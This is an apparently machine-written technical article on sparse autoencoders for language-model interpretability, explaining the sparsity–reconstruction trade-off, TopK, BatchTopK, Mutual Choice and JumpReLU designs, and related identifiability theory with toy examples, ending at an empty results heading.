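# Sparsity and Reconstruction Error in Sparse Autoencoders: Is the Trade-off Inherent?

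## How sparse autoencoders work and how the trade-off is plotted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out what the larger network represents. At each layer, a language model turns every token (a unit of text) into an activation, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The SAE approximates this list as a sum of a few directions from a large set it has learned. Using fewer directions per token tends to increase the reconstruction error, which is how far the sum lies from the original activation. Researchers call this relation the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They judge most new SAE designs by it, so it matters how much of the trade-off comes from the problem itself and how much from the way people build SAEs.

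### Why researchers decompose activations

Many single neurons, the individual entries in the list, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher learns little from looking at one of them. Researchers therefore usually look for directions, which are patterns spread across all the neurons of a layer. This approach rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) state it formally in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*: each feature of the text (such as mentioning a cat or having a happy tone) has a fixed direction, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature.

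Take a layer with only two neurons. Let "cat" have the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8). A sentence with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 then produces the activation

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

The first neuron responds to both concepts. Measuring "cat" along its own direction gives 2.6 instead of 2, and the extra 0.6 is interference from "happy". Garg and colleagues use the same pair of concepts to show that the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction used to write it. In this example, the reading direction (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to "happy", and measuring along it gives exactly 2.

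The remedy fails with a third feature because a plane has at most two independent directions. Representing more features than a network has dimensions is called superposition, and it can still work if few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features in a plane, whose directions are 120 degrees apart and whose values are never negative. If one feature is active, a readout along its direction gives the right value. The other two readouts are negative, so setting negative readouts to zero makes the recovery exact. If all three features are active at equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

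This arrangement depends on few features being active at the same time. Garg and colleagues prove that, for purely linear readouts, the number of neurons a layer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features it stores, but almost with the square of the number active at once.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents 256 SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Training an SAE, according to the paper, means assuming that activations break down into independent, interpretable features, that each feature has a direction and its strength is the length along that direction, that only a few features are active at a time, and that there are more features than dimensions. The paper acknowledges published counterexamples and treats these assumptions as a useful framework, which seems the right level of confidence.

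### The network and its training rules

An SAE has one hidden layer, much wider than the activation. Its hidden units are latents, and it is worth keeping that word apart from "feature". A feature belongs to the language model; a latent belongs to the SAE, and may or may not match a feature. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the network consists of two equations:

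z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation. The encoder subtracts an offset c, multiplies by a matrix E with one row per latent, and adds a bias b. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero, giving z, the list of latent values, most of which are zero in a well-trained SAE. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, which is a column of the matrix D. It then sums the results and adds c back to get the reconstruction x̂. The columns of D form the dictionary, and the number of columns is its width. He and colleagues use widths of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for activations of 4,096 numbers, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

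With so many latents an SAE could rebuild activations well by using hundreds or thousands of them at once, and nobody could interpret the result. Training therefore needs some pressure towards sparsity. The older method adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute latent values, weighted by the coefficient λ. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) notes that this count is not differentiable, so ordinary training cannot optimise it. The paper also explains why the columns of D must keep a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the columns to match,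 without making the latents any sparser. Even with that constraint, the L1 penalty pulls latent values below their proper size, an effect called shrinkage.

Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and put a hard rule in the encoder:

z = TopK(E(x − c))

TopK keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. If four latents have values 3.1, 0.4, 2.2 and 0.1 and k is 2, TopK keeps the first and third. The loss is the squared error alone, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, calling it "likely suboptimal", and say that ideally one would constrain the average instead. Later designs with an adaptive count, such as BatchTopK and JumpReLU, let the number of active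 latents vary between inputs while controlling its average.

### Four measurements

A toy example shows how the standard metrics work. It has four activations from a layer with two neurons, and an SAE with two latents whose directions are the two axes. The offset is zero and k is 1.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 1 | 0 |
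| (4, 4) | (4, 0) | 1 | 16 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

**L0** is the average number of active latents per input. If four inputs activate 1, 1, 1 and 0 latents, L0 is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

**Mean squared error** (MSE), the usual measure of reconstruction error, is the average of the last column: 16 / 4 = 4.

**Fraction of variance explained** (FVE) measures that error relative to the variance of the activations. The mean of the four activations is (2, 2), and each lies at a squared distance of 8 from it, so the variance is 8 and the FVE is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1. Gao and colleagues instead report a normalised MSE, the error divided by the error of always predicting the mean, which equals 1 − FVE.

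Papers define explained variance differently. He and colleagues divide the error by the squared length of the activation, while others divide it by the variance. In the toy case the average squared length is 16, so the same SAE would score 0.75 by their formula. Explained variance is therefore safe to compare within a paper, but often not between papers.

**The increase in language-model loss** is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. If that probability drops from 0.5 to 0.4 after the replacement, the loss rises by 0.22. In *Llama Scope*, He and colleagues measured an average increase of 0.162 for one of the wider SAEs, in a middle layer. In an early study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable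 Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the replacement at one layer of the small model Pythia-70M. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 25 to 40, which corresponds to a loss increase of 0.47.

Some papers convert the increase in loss into a percentage called loss recovered. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set 100% at the loss of the unmodified model and 0% at its loss when zeros replace the activation. If those losses were 3 and 10, and the loss with the SAE's reconstruction were 3.2, the SAE would have recovered 97%. Gao and colleagues object that replacing the activation with zeros damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores highly. Their largest SAE scores 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Shi and colleagues add that some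 papers use the mean activation instead of zeros to set the 0% point, so their percentages can't be compared with those from papers that use zeros.

### From single SAEs to a curve

Each trained SAE gives one point on the trade-off curve, with average L0 on the horizontal axis and MSE, FVE or language-model loss on the vertical axis. To get the rest of the curve, researchers train more SAEs with different values of λ or k, keeping the language model, layer, dictionary width and training data fixed.

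Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to such a series for GPT-4. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the formula gives a normalised MSE of about 0.47 at k = 32, 0.39 at k = 128 and 0.33 at k = 512. Increasing the number of active latents sixteenfold removes a little under a third of the error, and each fourfold increase removes less than the one before.

Papers that propose a new architecture plot one curve for the old design and one for the new, and compare their heights at the same average L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this for the Gated SAE, which decides whether a latent is active separately from estimating its strength. They varied λ on three language models, and gave the older design 50% more latents because the gated design takes up to 50% more compute to train. The Gated SAE had the better curve at every site they tested, and typically needed about half the L0 for comparable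 fidelity. They call this a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one axis without a loss on the other. Gao and colleagues find that TopK reconstructs better than the ReLU baseline and about as well as Gated SAEs. Only TopK can be set to an exact L0, so they interpolated between the other designs' points to compare them all at 128 active latents. He and colleagues report that switching from the L1 penalty to TopK cut L0 from around 150 to 50 without worsening explained variance or language-model loss.

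Each plotted point shows the error that one training run reached, which is not necessarily the lowest any SAE could reach at that L0. Some of the curves that Rajamanoharan and colleagues drew even show a worse fit for a less sparse SAE in places, which they attribute to difficulties in training.

By convention, when two SAEs have the same L0, the one with lower reconstruction error is considered better. This comparison doesn't determine which L0 is best, so researchers choose it by preference. An SAE with 30 active latents and one with 300 are both considered valid, though the first is easier to interpret and the second is more complete.

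If every input contained about twenty features, one might expect the error to fall steeply up to an L0 of twenty and then level off, leaving a visible knee in the curve. Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty and consistently found a smooth curve with no bump or knee. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts, but said that many more experiments would be needed to confirm it. Their caution was justified because the curve is an average over inputs. If some inputs contain five features and others fifty, many sharp bends at different places would blend into one smooth slope.

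### Three claims inside one word

"The trade-off" may mean any of three things, and being right about one doesn't make someone right about the others. The toy case shows how the three differ.

*Allowing fewer latents raises the lowest achievable error.* An SAE whose dictionary is the two axes reconstructs all four activations perfectly if it can use two latents per input. If it can use only one, it loses one coordinate of (4, 4), which raises the MSE from 0 to 4, and neither a better encoder nor longer training would lower it.

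*Giving every input the same k wastes some of the allowed latents.* At k = 1, each of the four inputs is allowed one latent, but (0, 0) needs none and (4, 4) needs two. If the SAE could use the spare latent allowance for (4, 4), it would reconstruct all four inputs exactly. The error would fall from 4 to 0, with the average still at one latent per input. Real activations will not divide so neatly, and experiments are needed to measure the gain in a language model.

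A sparse autoencoder can reach a better point on the curve without learning truer features. If k stays at 1 but the dictionary gains a third latent that points along the diagonal, that latent reconstructs (4, 4) alone, so the error drops to 0 while L0 stays at 0.75. These numbers are the same whether or not the language model represents the combination as a concept of its own. If it does, the latent has captured a real feature, but if it represents the two axes as separate features, the latent is a case of feature mixing, in which one direction contains parts of several features.

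The claim about fewer latents concerns how low the curve can go, and the claim about equal k concerns how much of its height comes from using the same number of latents for every input. The claim about truer features concerns what the curve measures. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could keep a separate latent for every possible direction of the activation and reconstruct everything perfectly, yet be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Some researchers have since argued, from synthetic data, that the curve can mislead at ordinary widths too. As Shi and colleagues observe, L0 counts the latents an SAE uses but does not show whether that number matches the sparsity of the data. That sparsity is the true L0, the average number of features actually present in an input, which researchers know when they have generated the data themselves but can only infer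 for a language model.

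## Mathematical arguments: which part of the trade-off is unavoidable

It takes only a few lines to prove that allowing fewer latents raises the lowest achievable error, or that a fixed k can waste latents. The same proofs show where each effect stops. It is harder to prove that the latents behind a good reconstruction are the right ones, and the simplest guarantee applies only to codes sparser than those most SAEs produce.

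### Why the lowest error cannot rise

For one activation x and a fixed dictionary D, a code is a list z of latent values, and its error is ‖x − Dz‖² (omitting the offset c for simplicity). Let E(k) be the lowest error any code with at most k non-zero values can reach.

1. A code with at most k non-zero values also has at most k + 1 of them.
2. The codes allowed at k + 1 therefore include every code allowed at k.
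3. The minimum over a larger collection cannot exceed the minimum over a part of it, so E(k + 1) ≤ E(k).

Since this holds for each input, it holds for the average over inputs. It also holds if the dictionary may change with k, because the old dictionary is still available at k + 1. And it holds if latent values cannot be negative, as in an SAE.

The proof applies to the best possible code, which a trained SAE may not find because it computes its code in a single pass through the encoder. So when Rajamanoharan and colleagues find curves that get worse in places as L0 rises, the cause must be the encoder or the training.

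Allowing one more active latent usually lowers the minimum error. Suppose the best code with k latents leaves a residual r, and an unused latent has a unit-length direction d whose dot product with r is positive. Switching that latent on at the value d·r reduces the squared error by (d·r)². *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) describes orthogonal matching pursuit, an old algorithm built on this step, which repeatedly adds the direction that removes the most error and then refits all the values.

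The error stops falling once it reaches zero. If an activation is an exact sum of s features, and the dictionary contains their directions, then a code using those features has s non-zero values and reconstructs the activation exactly. E(s) is then zero, and allowing more latents cannot lower it. For a whole dataset, the error reaches zero once every input is allowed as many latents as it has features.

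If the activation is a sum of s features plus a noise vector e, the true code leaves an error of ‖e‖², so E(s) is at most ‖e‖². Additional latents can lower the error further only by fitting the noise, which they do slowly. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best of 32,768 random directions removes less than 1% of the error from a random noise vector. The curve would therefore keep falling after the last feature, but its slope there would give no information about the features.

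So sparsity and reconstruction conflict only while some inputs have fewer active latents than features. No architecture can remove that conflict, but it doesn't imply that raising L0 must always reduce error substantially.

### What a fixed count costs

A sparse autoencoder can limit each of N inputs to at most k latents, or it can limit only the total across all N inputs to Nk. Any allocation that meets the per-input limit also meets the total limit, so the lowest possible error under the total limit is no higher than under the per-input limit.

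The marginal gain of an input's next latent is the amount by which adding it would lower that input's error. If input B's next latent would have a larger marginal gain than input A's last one, moving a latent from A to B lowers the total error and leaves the average count unchanged. At the best allocation no such swap is left, so a single cut-off separates the latents in use, whose marginal gains are at or above it, from each input's next latent, whose marginal gain would be at or below it. Economists use the same rule to divide a budget, spending until the marginal gain is equal everywhere.

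The rule is enough to identify the best allocation if each input's gains shrink as it receives more latents. Overlapping directions can break this condition. Suppose two latents have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (0, 10). Using either latent alone reduces the squared error from 100 to 64, and using both reduces it to zero. The first latent therefore gains 36 and the second gains 64, so a procedure that considers only the gain from the next latent would undervalue this input.

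The difficulty disappears when the directions are orthonormal (all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other), because the squared error then splits into separate terms, one per direction. Let cᵢ be the length of the activation along direction i. If latent i is off, its error term is cᵢ². Switching it on with the value cᵢ removes that error, whichever other latents are active. If every input must use k latents, the best code keeps each input's k largest values. If only the average number of active latents is fixed, the best code keeps every value above a threshold that is the same for all inputs.

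Suppose input A has squared magnitudes 9, 1 and 1 along three such directions, and input B has 9, 9 and 9. With no latents, the mean error is (11 + 27) / 2 = 19.

| Average latents per input | Errors of A and B, fixed k | Mean error, fixed k | Latents for A and B, adaptive count | Mean error, adaptive count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 18 | 10 | 1 and 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 and 9 | 5 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
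| 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 3 and 3 | 0 |

At an average of 2 latents per input, the fixed rule gives A a second latent that reduces its error by 1, when the same latent would reduce B's error by 9. The adaptive rule gives that latent to B instead, and the mean error drops from 5 to 1. The adaptive rule has no advantage at an average of 1, because the first latent reduces the error by 9 for both inputs, or at an average of 3, because both inputs already use all three latents. If A and B had the same three magnitudes, the two rules would give the same mean error at every average. The extra error from a fixed k therefore depends on how much inputs differ and on the average number of latents per input.

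The adaptive curve bends at an average of 2, which is the average number of large magnitudes (one in A, three in B). The fixed curve runs 19, 10, 5, 0 and has no bend there. An adaptive count lowers the trade-off curve but doesn't remove the trade-off, because the adaptive curve still falls on both sides of its bend, from 10 to 1 and then to 0.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) describes SAEs as allocating a limited number of matches between tokens and latents across a batch. TopK adds the constraint that each token gets at most k matches. Without that constraint, the obvious policy is to keep the largest latent values in the whole batch, as BatchTopK, the practical form of the single threshold, does. Ayonrinde points out that this policy relies on the "Monotonic Importance Heuristic", the assumption that the largest values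 are likely to reduce the error most. This is provably true for orthonormal directions, where keeping a latent reduces the squared error by the square of its value, but only approximate for the overlapping directions of a real dictionary. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", applying a threshold would have kept the interference of 0.6 as if it were signal.

### Target k and measured L0

The words "at most" in Ayonrinde's description of TopK matter when reading a trade-off curve, because the measured L0 can be lower than k. Many implementations apply a ReLU together with TopK. If k is 3 and the encoder's three largest results for a token are 3.1, 0.8 and −0.2, TopK selects all three but the ReLU sets the third to zero, leaving two active latents. For the same reason, the toy SAE in the previous section had k = 1 but an L0 of 0.75.

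Plotting such an SAE at its target k places it too far to the right and makes it look less sparse than it is. If two designs are compared at the same target, one can then look better because it uses more latents. A fair comparison matches their L0 instead. Although the ceiling lets some tokens use fewer than k latents, TopK can't reallocate the unused ones to tokens that need more.

### When a sparse code is unique

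The arguments so far concern how low the error can go. But we would learn little about the language model from a low error if several quite different sets of latents could produce it. The equation Dz = x alone does not determine the latents z, because with more directions than dimensions it has infinitely many solutions whenever it has one.

Sparse solutions are an exception. Bruckstein and colleagues define the spark of a dictionary as the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero even though not all the weights are. If two different codes give the same activation, applying the dictionary to their difference gives zero, so the difference has at least as many non-zero entries as the spark. It also can't have more non-zero entries than the two codes have in total. So if one code has fewer non-zero entries than half the spark,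 any other code for the same activation must have more than half, which makes the first code the sparsest.

Computing the spark would require searching through combinations of directions, which is hopeless for a large dictionary. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, are the source of a condition that is easy to check. It uses the coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two directions of length 1, measured as the absolute value of their inner product. If an activation has an exact code with

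L0 < (1 + 1/μ) / 2,

that code is the sparsest one and no other is equally sparse. (L0 here counts the latents active on a single input.)

The bound follows from the spark argument in one more step. Suppose p directions with nonzero weights add up to zero, and let a be the weight with the largest absolute value. If we move that term to the other side of the equation and project both sides onto its direction, one side has size |a|. The other has p − 1 terms, each with a weight of size at most |a| and an overlap of at most μ, so its size is at most (p − 1)μ|a|. Any dependent set therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ directions, and the bound is half that number.

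For the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, every overlap is 0.5 in absolute value, so the bound is 1.5 and guarantees only codes with one active latent. The code (1, 1, 0) has two active latents, but (0, 0, −1) gives the same reconstruction with one, because the first two directions sum to minus the third. An SAE cannot use the sparser code because its latent values are never negative. The theorem does not assume this restriction, so SAEs may do somewhat better than it suggests.

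How far does the guarantee reach in practice? Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, train SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b, a language model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. So many directions cannot all be nearly perpendicular in so few dimensions. For m directions in n dimensions, the Welch bound gives

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))),

which comes to about 0.020 for these sizes. Even a dictionary arranged perfectly would then have a guarantee that stops at an L0 of about 25. Random directions do worse. Their largest overlap would be about 0.12, and the guarantee would stop at 4. A trained dictionary may do worse still, because μ is a maximum over all pairs. One pair of latents with an overlap of 0.5, say for two related topics, brings the guarantee for the entire dictionary down to a single active latent.

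Many published SAEs have an L0 of 50 or more, above even the ideal limit. This does not show that their codes are ambiguous, because the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Bruckstein and colleagues stress that it is far weaker than the spark condition it comes from. A dictionary with random Gaussian entries in n dimensions has, with probability 1, the largest possible spark, n + 1. For 2,304 dimensions, this means that any exact code with up to 1,152 active latents is the unique sparsest one. However, this limit assumes that the reconstruction is exact. Two very different codes with a thousand latents each could give activations that differ by less than the SAE's ordinary error, and no one could then tell which code was right.

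A unique code also has to be found. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that, under the same coherence condition, the sparsest code can be found either by orthogonal matching pursuit or by minimising the sum of absolute values, the quantity in the L1 penalty. Both methods need more computation per input than an SAE's encoder, which measures the activation along one direction per latent and keeps the large results. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Schnass, 2014) gives a classical condition for this simpler procedure, which also depends on the strengths of the active directions. The weakest must exceed roughly 2sμ times the strongest, where s is the number of active directions. With μ at 0.020 and ten active directions, the weakest must be at least 40% as strong as the strongest. The condition assumes that the encoder and decoder use the same directions, but a trained encoder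 can learn different ones and reduce the interference.

### Whether the dictionary itself can be recovered

An SAE doesn't start with the right dictionary and look for codes. It has to learn both, and a separate body of theory asks when the true dictionary can emerge from the data. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, study learning by minimising the average sum of absolute code values while reproducing every input exactly. They call a dictionary locally identifiable if it is a local minimum of that objective, so that no small change to it gives a lower value. If each input combines s directions chosen at random out of K, with Gaussian strengths, a sufficient condition is

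√s · μ < 1 − (s − 1)/(K − 1).

When s is well below K, Wu and Yu's condition allows s to grow in proportion to 1/μ², whereas the Donoho–Elad uniqueness bound grows in proportion to 1/μ. For K = 2,304 and μ = 0.020, Wu and Yu's condition holds for up to about 900 active directions, while the uniqueness bound is 25.

The two numbers apply to different problems, however. Wu and Yu assume a complete dictionary, which has exactly as many directions as dimensions, so every activation has only one code. An SAE dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Wu and Yu only conjecture their result for such overcomplete dictionaries, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite it as covering them. In the nearest proven result, Schnass shows that an overcomplete dictionary can be recovered approximately with up to the order of 1/μ² active directions, and exactly with up to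 the order of 1/μ. Her theorem concerns a different training objective, which maximises the total strength of the s largest readings. She also notes that finding codes in a known dictionary succeeds on average with on the order of 1/μ² active directions, so the limit of 25 applies to the worst arrangement of active latents, not the typical one.

Wu and Yu also compare inputs that all have exactly s active directions with inputs that have s on average. Recovery is slightly harder when the number varies. With s = 1, any complete dictionary can be a local minimum if the number is fixed, but some dictionaries with a very large overlap (above 1 − 1/K) cannot be if it varies. The added difficulty shrinks as the dictionary grows, so at the sizes used with language models, variation in the number of features would not by itself be a serious obstacle.

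Like the uniqueness bound, the condition with √s is only sufficient. Wu and Yu also give a sharper condition that is almost necessary, since the true dictionary is not a local minimum if the inequality is reversed. This version takes a lot of computation and applies to the same idealised data. Neither line of theory shows that training from a random start will arrive at the true dictionary, since a local minimum helps only a search that begins nearby. Wu and Yu's theorems also assume that the data have no noise and that the active directions are drawn independently of their meaning, whereas the features of a text tend to occur in groups.

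TopK minimises squared error with a limit on the number of active latents, an objective that Schnass discusses as the K-SVD criterion. She reports that even with one active direction per input, the criterion can identify the true dictionary to arbitrary precision only if that dictionary is tight, meaning that its directions cover the space evenly. She conjectures that the same holds for more active directions. Schnass considers the criterion the most effective one for compression but says it causes complications for analysis, which is what researchers use SAEs for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that minimising the error leads to feature mixing when L0 is below the true L0. So even without training difficulties, a lower error at the same L0 does not prove that a dictionary is closer to the true one.

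### Counting bits instead of latents

If L0 and error can't identify the right dictionary, perhaps L0 is the wrong measure of simplicity. It counts the active latents but ignores how many latents there were to choose from, which is why the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues describe scores so well. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to measure description length, the number of bits needed to send the code to someone who already has the decoder. For a dictionary of width m, an approximate upper limit per input is

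description length ≈ L0 × (B + log₂ m).

Describing an active latent takes B bits for its value and log₂ m bits to identify it, where m is the SAE's width. A published SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, a width of 25,000 and B = 7 needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the opposite extreme, a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but they multiply the two terms where the formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006, so the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE, as they acknowledge, because it loses 7% of the variance and the other two methods lose none.

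Under the formula, doubling the dictionary adds one bit to each active latent. In the GPT-2 example, the total number of bits then falls only if L0 drops from 65 to 62 or lower at the same error. If L0 were the only measure, any drop would count as an improvement.

The difference matters most when two features sometimes occur together. Suppose each is present in 10% of inputs. An SAE can learn one latent for each, or add a third latent for the combination and let the first two fire only when their feature occurs alone. The error is the same, and the third latent always lowers L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues compute the description length here from the entropy of each latent, the average number of bits needed to report whether it is on. If the features are independent, they occur together in 1% of inputs, and the third latent cuts L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.94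 to 0.95 bits. If they occur together in 8% of inputs, the third latent lowers both measures, L0 to 0.12 and the description length to 0.69 bits. Minimising description length therefore discourages needless latents for combinations, but it would still add one for a frequent combination, even if the language model represented the two features separately.

Hierarchies produce a disagreement in the other direction. An ordinary SAE can describe animals with one latent for birds and one for all other animals, and never activate both at once. A code that first encodes "animal", and encodes "bird" only when "animal" is on, has a higher L0 but always needs fewer bits, so selecting for low L0 would reject it.

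To apply the idea, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix an error tolerance, train SAEs of different widths and L0s that all meet it, round the latent values as coarsely as it permits, and choose the SAE whose description takes the fewest bits. Their one experiment uses BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at a mean squared error of 0.0150. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. This is the desired pattern, but it was judged by looking at samples of latents from small images. The experiment did not test language-model activations, where nobody knows in advance which features an SAE should find.

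Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method cannot pick an L0 for a given width, because it requires the candidate SAEs to reconstruct about equally well. By the monotonicity argument, a lower L0 at a fixed width generally means a higher error, so SAEs with clearly different L0s won't have the same error. If researchers instead admit every SAE whose error is below the tolerance, the formula favours the smallest L0 that qualifies, so their choice of tolerance determines the answer.

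## Experiments with thresholds that let the count vary

When directions are perpendicular, the best way to vary the number of active latents from input to input is to apply a single threshold to all inputs. Several SAE designs apply this idea to real activations, whose directions overlap. BatchTopK and Mutual Choice set the threshold using a batch of inputs, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

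### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, changed how the TopK encoder selects latents. BatchTopK pools the latent activations of all n inputs in a batch, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero, whereas TopK keeps k for each input. The average is still k latents per input, but any one input may have more or fewer.

Take a batch of three inputs, an SAE with four latents, and k = 2, so that BatchTopK keeps six values.

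| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.0, 0.6 | 5.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 4.0, 3.5 | 4.0, 3.5, 2.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.0, 1.2 | 3.0, 1.2 |

BatchTopK differs from TopK here only in discarding A's 0.6 and keeping B's 2.8. If the directions are perpendicular, each discarded value adds its square to the error, so the mean squared error would be 2.80 under TopK and 0.30 under BatchTopK. Both methods use an average of two latents per input.

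During training, whether a latent stays active on an input depends on what else is in the batch. If this were also true in use, the same text could activate different latents on different occasions. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training, which they estimate by averaging the smallest positive value kept in each of many batches. In the example, the smallest value kept is 1.2. If two other batches gave 1.6 and 1.1, the threshold would be 1.3.

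At a threshold of 1.3, input C loses its second latent, and the average over the three inputs falls from 2 to 1.67. Real batches are much larger (4,096 inputs in these experiments), so the smallest surviving value should vary less. But the L0 of a BatchTopK SAE in use is still only approximately k, so researchers have to measure it.

### Mutual Choice and Feature Choice

Ayonrinde developed the same selection rule, called Mutual Choice, at about the same time. He describes selection as matching tokens (the rows of the table above) with latents (the columns). Like BatchTopK, Mutual Choice drops TopK's limit on each row and keeps the largest values anywhere in the table.

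Feature Choice instead limits the columns, so each latent matches a set number of tokens. If that number were one in the example, latent 1 would keep A's 5.0 and drop B's 4.0, even though 4.0 is larger than any value in the other three columns. A token can still have any number of latents, and B would keep two.

Giving all latents the same number of tokens works badly. Ayonrinde found that latent frequencies in published SAEs roughly follow Zipf's law, with a few very common latents and many rare ones. Feature Choice therefore gives the latent of rank i a number of tokens proportional to 1/(i + β). He fitted β = 6.8 for GPT-2 Small, which gives the most common latent about 129 times as many tokens as the thousandth most common. Allocating tokens this way improved loss recovered by more than 10% over giving every latent the same number.

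The column limits are meant to prevent dead latents, which never become active and so waste part of the dictionary. Under Feature Choice every latent is active in every batch, and Ayonrinde reports no dead latents even in an SAE with 34 million latents. Mutual Choice does not guarantee this, so he trains it with an extra loss that makes rarely used latents help reconstruct the remaining error. BatchTopK uses a similar loss, taken from TopK, but applies it only to latents that are already dead.

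### JumpReLU

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave every latent its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 3 when its feature is present and, because of interference from other features, 0.4 when the feature is absent. An ordinary ReLU would leave the latent active in both cases. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.4 would remove the false positive but shrink the true value to 2.6. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the false positive and leave the 3 unchanged.

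The loss penalises the number of active latents directly, without the L1 penalty as a substitute:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents).

The difficulty is in training the thresholds. Moving a threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes nothing for an input unless its encoder result lies between the two, in which case the latent switches off abruptly. The loss for a single input therefore has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. But the average over many inputs changes smoothly, because a small rise in the threshold switches the latent off for a small share of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of this average:

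slope = (G − λ) × p.

Here p is the density of inputs whose encoder result lies at the threshold, and G is the average amount by which the squared error would rise if the latent were off for those inputs. Training estimates the slope from the few inputs whose results fall within a narrow window around the threshold. The SAE uses the true step in the forward pass and substitutes this estimate for the step's missing derivative in the backward pass, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The penalty acts only on the thresholds, and all the other parameters learn from the reconstruction error alone, which avoids shrinkage.

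If G is larger than λ, gradient descent lowers the threshold and more latents become active. If G is smaller, the threshold rises. The threshold stops moving when G equals λ, which is the same for every latent. This is the same rule of equal marginal gains, but with a fixed penalty per active latent instead of a fixed total. If the directions were perpendicular, G would be θ², every threshold would settle at √λ, and JumpReLU would reduce to a single global threshold. When directions overlap, the thresholds can differ.

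Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b and found that their thresholds differed. The BatchTopK threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected, since a lower cut-off lets more latents through. The JumpReLU thresholds were much lower, but they rose and spread further apart as L0 increased. The encoder biases also rose, and the higher thresholds may simply offset them, so a threshold's size is hard to interpret without the biases.

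The main practical drawback of JumpReLU is that λ controls L0 only indirectly, so reaching a particular L0 takes several training runs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest a different penalty, λ(L0/target − 1)². They write it for a single input, and that form would push every input towards the same count, much as a fixed k does. Applying the penalty to the batch average of L0 would let the count vary between inputs.

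### Results on language models

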